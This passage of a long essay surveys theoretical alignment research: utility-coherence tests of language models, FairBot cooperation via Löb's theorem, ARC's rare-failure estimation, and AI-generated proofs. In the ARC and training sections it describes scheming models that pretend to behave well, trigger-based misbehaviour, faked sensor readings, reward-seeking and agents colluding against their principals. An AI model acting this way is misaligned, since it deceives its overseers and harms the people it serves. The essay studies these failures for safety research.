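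The 16 model configurations passed only about 60 per cent of these tests on average, although they ordered two versions of the same outcome correctly 97 per cent of the time. The standard version of GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent, or 59 per cent if it could reason before answering. The mid-sized version passed 54 and 74 per cent respectively, so coherence did not consistently increase with size. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80 per cent with reasoning, though it had drafted the seven versions, which may have helped. Models were much more consistent about saving lives and species than about religion or personal freedom.

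The test is strict because one small dip makes a whole series fail. Rising curves fitted the results closely overall, so the models generally responded to improvements. An approximate utility function would therefore predict the trend well but often get the next step wrong.

Reversing the order of the options causes larger changes. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. They asked six sets of questions of varying severity, each in both orders, which gave 60 sets of answers. In 36 of the 60, the model's more likely choice on every pair fit a single ranking of seven moral principles. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or changed how the answers violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged all the answers for each model, four of the five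 appeared to have one consistent ranking.

An invented example shows how averaging can do this.

| Choice | One order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Y over Z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| X over Z | 40% | 90% | 65% |

With the options in one order, the model usually picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which is a cycle. Reversing the order produces a cycle in the other direction. Averaged across both orders, the model's choices contain no cycle and rank X above Y above Z.

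Wasson and colleagues regard the consistent ranking as an artefact of averaging. But these numbers would also arise if the model had a steady 65 per cent preference in each case and whichever option came first gained 25 percentage points. Averaging would then remove the order bias and recover a real ranking, as Mazeika's team intended. The averages alone cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, someone who asks the question once may get an answer that the average ranking does not predict.

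Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found inconsistencies that position bias is unlikely to explain fully. They tested seven models of at most about 35 billion parameters, presenting the options in both orders and using four wordings. The inconsistencies appeared both in the pooled answers and within each order and wording. In dilemmas about a runaway car, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Their statistical test assumes that utilities are equally noisy for all items. Mazeika's formula does not assume this, but neither can produce such a cycle.

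They suggest that a model may answer from several rankings, each consistent, much as three voters with consistent preferences can produce a cycle by majority vote. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one in Gemma 4 31B to nearly five in DeepSeek-R1 14B. Wasson's team tested different models with a different method and found that a mixture fitted only 13 of 60 sets of answers. Some models may therefore have no stable set of rankings.

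Later work also suggests that the language of the question matters more than earlier work implied. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas into English changed the probabilities of eight models' choices by about 20 percentage points on average. However, not all sensitivity to context is a fault. According to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than for use. People respond to such cues too, and buying a treat is arguably a different outcome from making a routine purchase.

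### From stated choices to behaviour

A utility function may summarise a model's answers without influencing anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated Mazeika's procedure, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

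Judges who did not know which outcome the prompt had promised preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, because judges preferred the work done after an appeal to make a strong effort in 76.8 per cent of comparisons. The models may not have treated the sponsor's promise as real, but their work did get worse when the promise was to fund something harmful. That decline could reflect training to avoid harm rather than the models' own rankings.

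Some other behaviour matches the fitted preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models showed more concern for others and the environment when researchers asked about their preferences than when they played strategic games. A fitted utility therefore seems most useful for predicting choices that resemble the questions used to fit it.

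### Which systems the idealisation fits

Expected-utility theory describes some AI systems because programmers built them to maximise expected utility. A chess program that searches for the move with the best estimated chance of winning is close to a literal maximiser. But it evaluates only positions on the board, so maximising doesn't lead it to seek money or stop anyone from switching it off. Maximisation leads to such behaviour only in a system whose model of the world includes things like money or being switched off, and whose objective they can affect.

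Expected-utility theory is a useful approximation of the average answers given by the language models in these experiments, especially on subjects where their choices are consistent. It can mislead people who use it to predict a single answer, and even more so those who treat the fitted utilities as motives. GPT-4o's apparent exchange rate between American and Japanese lives would be a serious concern if someone asked the model to allocate medical aid, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would act on its own to sacrifice American lives to save Japanese ones.

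Neither conclusion settles what to expect of agents trained on long tasks and rewarded for results. The argument from training is strongest for such agents, but most of these experiments tested only choices between two options. Bradley and Thébault's re-sanctioning would require evidence about the agents themselves. Researchers could give an agent the same task by different routes, improve one of the available outcomes, and see whether the agent's choices still fit one utility function. They could repeat the test as training continues to see whether the agent becomes more like a maximiser or only better at its task.

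## What theorems about idealised AI systems establish

Alignment theorists borrowed expected-utility theory, but they have also proved theorems of their own, usually about systems far simpler than the ones companies deploy. In one line of work, programs read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. In another, researchers calculate, without running the network, how a neural network with random weights behaves on average. Both have produced surprising results, but it is unclear how much of this work applies to trained networks.

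### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

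A player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect, they get 1 point each, though they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The game is played only once, so neither can build a reputation or retaliate later.

Now suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies get 2 each, and someone who replaces their copy with a defecting program gets only 1. But adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, even though they still work the same way.

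FairBot uses a less strict test. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also be used to describe what computer programs do.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate when they play each other. Both programs' searches for a proof look bound to fail, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems to depend on the other having found one first. Critch later asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them gave the right answer for a valid reason.

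### Löb's theorem

Their proof relies on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let □φ stand for the statement that φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic. Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, so □φ is itself a statement of arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that if □φ → φ has a proof, then φ has a proof.

By Löb's theorem, if someone can prove in arithmetic that a statement φ is true if it is provable, they can also prove φ. For example, a proof that 1 = 2 is true if it is provable would let them prove that 1 = 2. So unless φ is provable, no one can prove in arithmetic that a proof of φ would be trustworthy.

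To prove the theorem, logicians construct a statement ψ about its own provability, which is equivalent to □ψ → φ. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has one too, because it is equivalent to ψ. So does □ψ, because checking the proof of ψ shows that it exists, and one can write out the check as a proof. Combining the two gives a proof of φ. Therefore □ψ → □φ.
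2. By assumption, □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so this proves ψ.
4. Since ψ now has a proof, □ψ holds, and φ follows from step 2.

Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes φ true. This reasoning uses only FairBot's code, so one can prove □φ → φ in Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

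Defectors cannot exploit FairBot, provided that nobody can prove false statements about programs' outputs in Peano arithmetic. An opponent therefore never gets the 3 points for defecting against a cooperator, and gets at most 2. This is why *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) can treat a pair of FairBots as an equilibrium, in which neither designer gains by replacing their own FairBot. FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written in different programming languages or use different formal systems. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, reports that researchers have since checked proofs of this kind by computer.

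The theorem can also be used to prove mutual defection. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds friendlier than FairBot. But if φ is the statement that two such programs both defect, the same argument shows that they do. A designer who relied on intuition would probably have got both this case and FairBot's wrong.

### How long the search must be

The original FairBot may search through proofs of any length, so it might never stop. Critch limited the proofs to *k* characters and had the program defect if it found none within that limit. A very small limit rules out every useful proof, so two such programs defect against each other.

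Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Suppose one can prove, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f* grows fast enough, one can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. When *p*(*k*) is the statement that two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate, *f*(*k*) is *k*, and they cooperate once *k* is large enough.

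This works because the proof grows much more slowly than the limit. The main argument is the same for every limit, and applying it to a particular limit mostly means writing that number down. A million takes 20 binary digits and a billion takes 30, so a limit a thousand times larger adds very little to the proof. Critch also showed that different programs with different limits cooperate, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will.

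Critch did not work out how large the limit has to be. Levine lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of the conclusion can be, given a proof of Löb's assumption of a certain length. A usable formula would, in Levine's words, turn the theorem "into a budget". Levine also notes that Critch's argument relies on some bounds on proof length eventually exceeding others, and that someone still has to show this is provable within the formal system itself. As a first experiment, Levine suggests finding the smallest limit at which two simple programs cooperate, using a weak formal system.

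A short proof may also take a long time to find. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ strings of 100 characters, so no computer could try them all. A practical FairBot would need a method for narrowing the search, or its opponent would have to supply the proof for it to check.

### Reading a network with billions of weights

A language model has source code in a literal sense, consisting of a short program that runs the network and a file of billions of weights. Two companies could exchange these files before their AI agents negotiated. Each could run the other's model on a chosen input, and if the model involved no randomness, a record of the calculation would prove what it did on that input.

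FairBot's theorem depends on a line of code that makes FairBot cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A trained network has no such line, so someone would have to show from its weights that evidence of an opponent's cooperation always leads it to cooperate. The theorem also assumes that the code each program reads is the code its opponent runs. For an AI agent that searches the web or calls other software, the weights are only part of what determines its behaviour.

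A program can simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. Levine describes work by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer on programs that simulate each other but occasionally act without simulating, since otherwise the simulations would never end. Suppose each program cooperates outright 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice. The chain of simulations will reach a program that cooperates outright after 20 programs on average. However, a network that could distinguish a simulation from the real game might cooperate only in the simulation.

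Developers could also put a short, readable program in charge of the final decision and use the network only for advice. FairBot's theorem might then apply to the short program, but not to the network. A third option is to replace proof with a degree of confidence. Levine points to logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It shows that such confidence can be made precise, but it doesn't show that anyone can compute it for a large network.

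Even successful cooperation may be bad for everyone else. Levine warns that AI agents that can read each other might collude against the people they work for. Two shops' pricing programs, for instance, could cooperate by keeping prices high.

### Estimating behaviour without sampling

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are trying to use a network's weights to estimate how it will behave. They are most interested in failures too rare to appear in tests. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no catastrophe, the true rate could be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion.

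ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how understanding a system could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. In the example, the catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew this could estimate the three probabilities from about 3 million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

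ARC conjectures that a "mechanistic" method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing, if it has a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation need not make sense to a human, but it can't be much longer than the list of weights. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the basic rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble those already seen. If a network outputs 1 on 100 test inputs, sampling suggests that it usually outputs 1. A mechanistic method whose initial estimate of the average was 0 would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, unless it was given a reason to expect the same elsewhere.

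In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, then applies a function to each result. In most of their experiments the function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The team drew the weights at random, kept them fixed, and estimated the network's average output for inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

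For example, if a number has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its mean after ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An average of 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

Each value in the next layer is a weighted sum of many such results, so its distribution is again close to normal, particularly in a wide network. The team tracks the remaining differences from a normal distribution with quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. The method updates the cumulants layer by layer until it reaches the output.

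If the network has width *n* and the method tracks cumulants up to order *K*, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ. With *K* = 3, doubling the width should cut the error to an eighth. For a network of fixed depth and a target error of *ε*², sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², because each run uses every weight. The best version of the new method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*², so its advantage grows with the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions rather than ReLU, requires a target error no larger than about 1/*n*², and holds on average over random weights.

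The experiments agreed well with the theory. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with 2 hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 in networks with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but a small fraction of the operations takes up most of the running time in the current implementation, so the practical gain is less certain.

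The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the network would exceed 3, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples. Their typical error was below 30 per cent even for events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000. Such events are about a hundred times too rare for that many samples to detect, and sampling estimates their probability less accurately than guessing zero does.

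### From random weights to trained ones

Deployed networks don't have random weights. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and the network needs those dependencies to do anything useful. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary sampling. They suggest this may be because their guarantees apply only to random networks.

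ARC's earlier work included trained networks. *Low probability estimation in language models* introduced the task of estimating how often a model's output has some property that is too rare for ordinary sampling to find. According to the summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling, and the team then turned to simpler random networks. This may have been the sensible order, but it moved the research further from the systems that matter.

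To apply the method to a trained network, someone has to explain what the network learned in training, ideally using little more computation than the training did. Wu and colleagues propose dividing the weights into a structured part and a random part. In an overview for ARC in June 2026, Michael Winer, one of Wu's co-authors, wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

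He also explains why ARC wants to watch training instead of studying only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite any program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no practical analysis of them would work. Someone who had recorded each piece of structure as it formed might still have an explanation of the network.

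### Objections from a former colleague

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left doubting that its full plan would succeed. He published his objections with ARC's support, and ARC recommends his posts.

Matolcsi's greatest worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is about facts that a network has learned from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote those words together, and nothing inside the network explains why they did. Anyone explaining the network's behaviour has to take some facts like this as given. But if they also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, they will miss a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi did not see how ARC could tell which facts it could take as given and which it had to explain.

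He also doubted that the search for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program rewarded for finding deep explanations might get stuck rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the deception.

Mark Xu of ARC replied that training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorise and which to derive from general principles, yet it learns to do both. If ARC scored explanations in a way that paralleled training, the explanations should treat as given only what the network treats as given. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training needs only to find a network that performs well, whereas ARC's search also has to uncover scheming that may not affect performance.

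Hilton defended a more limited goal, a formal account of explanations that worked on neural networks. He thought it would probably be useful for something even if ARC's specific plans failed. But after discussing it with others, he agreed that no realistic use of it in alignment could avoid the problem of learned facts. He still expected that problem to be easier to solve once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

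Paul Christiano, whose ideas had shaped the agenda, answered in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only when they come from outside data. For example, ARC should be able to predict how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing a batch of games. He no longer thinks ARC must decide which details deserve an explanation. One explanation about as large as the network should cover its structure, and extra computation should account for the rest.

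This answers the objection about drawing a line, at least for systems without outside data, but only by making a much larger claim. Christiano acknowledges that the agenda now looks more ambitious, but considers it easier to prove wrong. That is an improvement on a plan whose failures one could always blame on inexplicable facts. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge.

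Another objection comes from *Low Probability Estimation*, in which Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts, multiplying the probabilities gives 8 in a trillion. But unkind people may also tend to write untrue things, and studying the model's weights may not reveal how often they do. Winer answers that researchers can safely learn about the inputs by sampling, because nature has not been trained to fool them. This answer is less reassuring when other AI systems write many of the inputs.

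Matolcsi also describes a model that behaves well until it is given the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Any distribution of test inputs will give those factors an extremely low probability, so even an accurate estimate of the risk will look negligible. He reports that ARC acknowledges this problem and hopes to solve it with more sophisticated methods.

ARC also hopes to detect when a model produces a good result for the wrong reason, as when an AI guarding a diamond lets someone steal it and then fakes the camera picture. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* points out that a scheming model may always act for the same reason, to gain power eventually, in which case its betrayal would not look unusual. Winer concedes that he cannot explain how such detection would work, and ARC has largely set it aside.

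Matolcsi recalls that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, while his own estimate was much lower. Someone could accept his estimate and still think the research worth doing, because a successful method would be so valuable. He and the researchers disagree about how likely ARC is to find a solution, but they agree that it does not have one yet.

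### What the idealised results are good for

Critch compares the study of FairBots to Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear deterrence, which began with very simple games. Theorists commonly defend such work by saying that it shows what is possible, provides definitions, and lets others relax the assumptions one at a time.

Both programmes show that something is possible by refuting a general claim that it isn't, and an artificial counterexample is enough for that. FairBot refutes the claim that self-interested programs must defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and Wu and colleagues refuted the claim that nobody can beat sampling at predicting a neural network's average output. But a sceptic can accept both results and still doubt that anyone will achieve the same with a trained language model.

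The definitions may apply more widely than the theorems. Critch's condition for a fair program suggests asking whether good evidence that the other side will cooperate is enough to make any given AI agent cooperate. Researchers can investigate that by experiment, without Löb's theorem. ARC's comparison with sampling also applies to any network, since researchers can measure the error of two methods that use the same amount of computing. ARC's lack of a definition of "mechanistic" is a bigger problem, because nobody can prove or refute its main conjecture without one.

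Relaxing assumptions one at a time has worked well within each research programme. Researchers studying program games started with exact copies, moved on to programs with unlimited proof searches, and then to different programs with limited searches. Wu and colleagues obtained similar results with functions other than ReLU. ARC has extended its methods to other random problems and launched a public contest to improve them. The theory has also been useful in practice. When Wu and colleagues removed two adjustments suggested by their error analysis, the method stopped becoming more accurate as networks got wider.

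None of these steps removed the most important assumption. Every FairBot has a readable rule, and the proof for wide networks depends on random weights. In Musgrave's terms, these are domain assumptions, and today's language models fall outside the domain. Bradley and Thébault would ask for a new justification before applying the results to trained networks, and small changes to the old assumptions do not provide one.

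Board games would be a good test case. Winer discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned several of them without any human examples. In principle, the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce all its weights. If ARC's researchers cannot predict how often such a network wins without playing the games, they will not be able to attribute the failure to messy real-world data.

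## How theorists should enter alignment

Theorists who have never worked on alignment can start from the tools they know or from a safety problem. Levine arranged the survey by mathematical field, so that logicians, probabilists and algebraists can each find an open problem at the end of their own section. The Alignment Project at Britain's AI Security Institute, which also recruits theorists, starts with ways AI systems could turn out unsafe and then looks for theory that might help.

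### Starting from a field or from a failure

Levine's section on algebra shows what recruiting theorists by the tools they know can do well. A language model seems to distinguish millions of concepts, or features, though each of its layers has only thousands of dimensions. One hypothesis is that it stores features as directions nearly at right angles to each other, and that the resulting errors are tolerable because few features are active at once. In two dimensions, for example, five features could point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If two neighbours are active together, reading off one gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1.

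Mathematicians who study compressed sensing, a way of reconstructing a signal from few measurements, will recognise the problem. If at most *s* of *m* features are active, they can recover the features exactly from a number of random measurements proportional to *s* log(*m*/*s*). For ten active features out of a million, the number of measurements is a constant times about 115.

The theorem assumes that the directions are known, but in a trained network researchers have to look for them. They use sparse autoencoders, programs that rebuild a network's activity from as few learned directions as possible. Mathematicians can prove that similar methods find the true directions if features appear in well-spread combinations. But in a language model some features usually appear together, and a sparse autoencoder might merge them into one. Levine's open problem is to work out when the autoencoder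 finds the true directions and when it merges them. A specialist in compressed sensing could start on this problem at once because they already know which assumption fails.

Recruiting mathematicians for the tools they already know saves the years that an engineer would need to learn the mathematics. But a mathematician who picks the problem that best fits a favourite method has little reason to ask whether it is the one that matters, so Levine has to make that judgement for the recruits.

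AISI's *Learning Theory*, one part of the Alignment Project's agenda, is organised around the points at which learning can fail. Some theorists hope to supervise powerful AI systems by having them debate each other, and have tried to prove that honesty wins at equilibrium. AISI raises two problems that remain after such a proof, when a game theorist might have considered the work finished. First, the proof applies to a trained system only if training has come close enough to the equilibrium, and AISI asks whether learning theory could detect this. Second, some proofs guarantee honesty in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in 1,000 and a system makes a million decisions, it may fail in 1,000 of them, so AISI asks how to restrict what a system can do in those cases.

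A theorist who starts from a failure may find the question too vague to answer. For example, AISI would like a statistic that reveals whether a model is concealing an objective different from the one it was trained on. Before anyone can prove a theorem about that, somebody has to define what it means for a network to have an objective and to conceal it. Levine's problems are easier to start on because someone has already defined their terms.

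The two approaches overlap more than their layouts suggest. Learning theory is a mathematical field, and Levine chose topics with safety in mind. Arranging problems by field is a sensible way to reach mathematicians, as long as people who understand the failures choose the problems.

### What the people who train models know

Alignment already belongs to other researchers by Mäki's definition, because people at AI companies and elsewhere regard it as their task. They have few settled results for newcomers to displace, so the greater danger is that newcomers will ignore what engineers and experimenters know, much of which is about what works rather than why it works.

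AISI lists engineering practices that theorists have not explained. Engineers know that certain batch sizes (the number of examples a program processes before adjusting its weights) work better than others, and they know which schedules for the size of those adjustments tend to succeed. Nobody is sure whether the randomness of small batches helps training or is only a convenience. Suppose a theorist proves that training in tiny steps without randomness leads to a harmless system. An engineer would know that nobody trains large models that way, but might not know whether the difference matters. AISI wants theorists either to explain such practices or to give reasonable assurance that they can be ignored.

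Ignorance of practice can also affect what a model appears to show. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) takes an evolutionary model that Brennan and Lo published in 2011 and applies it to AI agents. The population consists of copies of one agent, such as all the deployed instances of an assistant. In each generation, every copy faces the same situation, and the copies that take the action humans reward leave copies of their own.

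Suppose the assistant can send a document or withhold it, and humans reward sending in 70 per cent of generations. If every copy always sends, the whole population dies out the first time humans reward withholding. If a fraction *f* of the copies send, long-run growth per generation is proportional to

*f*^0.7 × (1 − *f*)^0.3

which is largest when *f* is 0.7. Selection therefore favours a population that sends 70 per cent of the time, although sending is the better bet in any one generation.

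This result depends on the assumption that one wrong choice by every copy ends the line. If a company would instead correct the assistant and carry on, always sending might do better. Someone who manages such a product would know which is more likely, but nobody could find out from the evolutionary model.

### A theory of what training selects

Some formal work comes from people who already study how AI companies train models. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research try to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures behind these changes. They developed it so that researchers could test arguments that had mostly been qualitative, and they checked it on several training pipelines and models.

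The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what its grader will reward instead of what its users want. Suppose a developer has enough computing for 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same environment, all 1,000 can strengthen a trick that works only there. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 environments, only 10 can strengthen each such trick, but all 1,000 can still strengthen reward-seeking.

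*Physics of RL* describes a toy model that led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough. The boundary for this is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of the initial rate of reward-seeking against the variety of training, so multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in the initial rate.

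If this holds for large models, it is awkward for developers, who vary training to make models more widely useful. Researchers could test it by training copies of a model with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments. That would be a harder test than using a framework to explain changes in past runs.

A similar question arises in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

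Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of offspring, and bars mark averages. The first term on the right measures selection, which raises the average if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second measures transmission, or how offspring differ from their parents.

Suppose a model checks its work in 20 per cent of its attempts at a problem. It succeeds in 60 per cent of those attempts and 40 per cent of the others. If training reproduced attempts in proportion to their success, the share with checking would rise to 0.12/0.44, or about 27 per cent. The whole rise would come from selection, because checking itself would not change.

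The Price equation is true of any population once someone has counted the offspring, so in Friedman's terms it is closer to a filing system than to a hypothesis. AI systems in training do not have offspring, so a researcher who applies the equation to them has to say how reward takes the place of offspring, and that claim can be wrong.

One experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on features inside a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems, with rewards only for correct answers. The researchers measured features at the twelfth layer and trained only later layers, so the same text always produced the same features. This removed the transmission term, so a feature's average could change only if the model wrote different text. The equation accurately accounted for the changes over 20 updates. The model's answers kept improving after the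 features levelled off, so selection on those features did not account for everything the model learned. To design this test, the researchers had to know which parts of a network they could freeze without stopping it from learning.

Apollo Research took up formal work because its usual methods could not answer its main question. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that the organisation prioritised studying how scheming arises over testing current models, because such tests cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo still uses tests to generate hypotheses. This is close to the order Coase recommended, in which people who already know the subject learn the techniques they need.

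### When proofs become cheap

Lazear thought that other social scientists were better at identifying issues and economists were better at providing answers. Mathematicians could offer alignment researchers the same division of labor, but AI has begun to provide answers too. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that many researchers had expected 2.

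Suppose a team takes two weeks to formulate a question about an AI system, six months to prove a theorem, and two weeks to check that the theorem answers the question. The proof takes about 87 per cent of the time. If AI can find the proof in a day, that falls to about 3 per cent. The team then spends nearly all its time on the question and the check, so a mathematician who contributed only the proof has much less to offer.

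Mathematicians had stated these famous problems precisely long before an AI system worked on them, but few questions in alignment have been stated that precisely. Even when a problem is well stated, the choice of starting point may matter. In *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, Virani (2026) recounts how 10,000 OpenAI agents produced an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. People still dispute how far the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and others had guided OpenAI to its starting point.

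Theoretical computer scientists are already changing how they judge papers. The programme committee of STOC, one of their leading conferences, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under the authors' names, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, while the public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* (2026) showed 1,665. The increase makes it harder for reviewers to find out whether authors understand their papers, though it doesn't show how many failed to.

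Mathematicians now have some experience of outsiders entering their subject. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, describes a declaration on AI and mathematics that more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed by June. He says the main goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding, and wants the discipline to keep its autonomy as the AI industry pours resources into proving theorems. A safety engineer may care less about the autonomy of mathematics, but still needs someone who understands a proof well enough to tell when it no longer applies.

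### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Levine imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. For example, a mathematician may need to know that *x* + 1/*x* is at least 2 for every positive number, but enter the statement for whole numbers only. A proof checker will accept a proof of the entered statement and cannot detect that the mathematician meant something else.

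A theorem's title and its content can differ in the same way. Levine describes *Robust agents contain causal world models*, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Suppose treatment A works only against one disease and treatment B only against another. Researchers tell an AI agent the probability *α* that a patient has the first disease, and watch which treatment it chooses as *α* rises. If the agent switches from B to A at *α* = 0.25, it is acting as if A works three times as often against its disease as B does against the other, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Richens and Everitt proved that many such experiments would reveal an approximate causal model of the agent's environment, as long as the agent chooses well in all of them.

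Despite the word "contain", the result does not imply that the network stores such a model anywhere. The proof also assumes that researchers know the agent's goal, can query its policy exactly and without limit, and are studying decisions that do not alter the conditions the agent's score depends on. An engineer cannot use the result to find out an unfamiliar agent's goal, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs.

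A similar weakness can be hard to see in quantitative work. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) extends the theory of how well a program's success on sampled examples predicts its success on new ones, applying it to requirements as well as examples. A requirement sets an acceptable limit on a measure of error in a set of situations. A driverless car might have one requirement for ordinary roads and another for rare hazards, so that better imitation of routine human driving could not make up for hitting a pedestrian. The idea follows what practitioners already do when they design several objectives by hand.

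They measure a violation by how far the error exceeds its limit, squared, with all errors between 0 and 1. To estimate how much worse a system does on requirements in general than on those used in training, to within *ε* and with a probability of failure of at most *δ*, their simplest method needs

*N* = 8 ln(4/*δ*)/*ε*²

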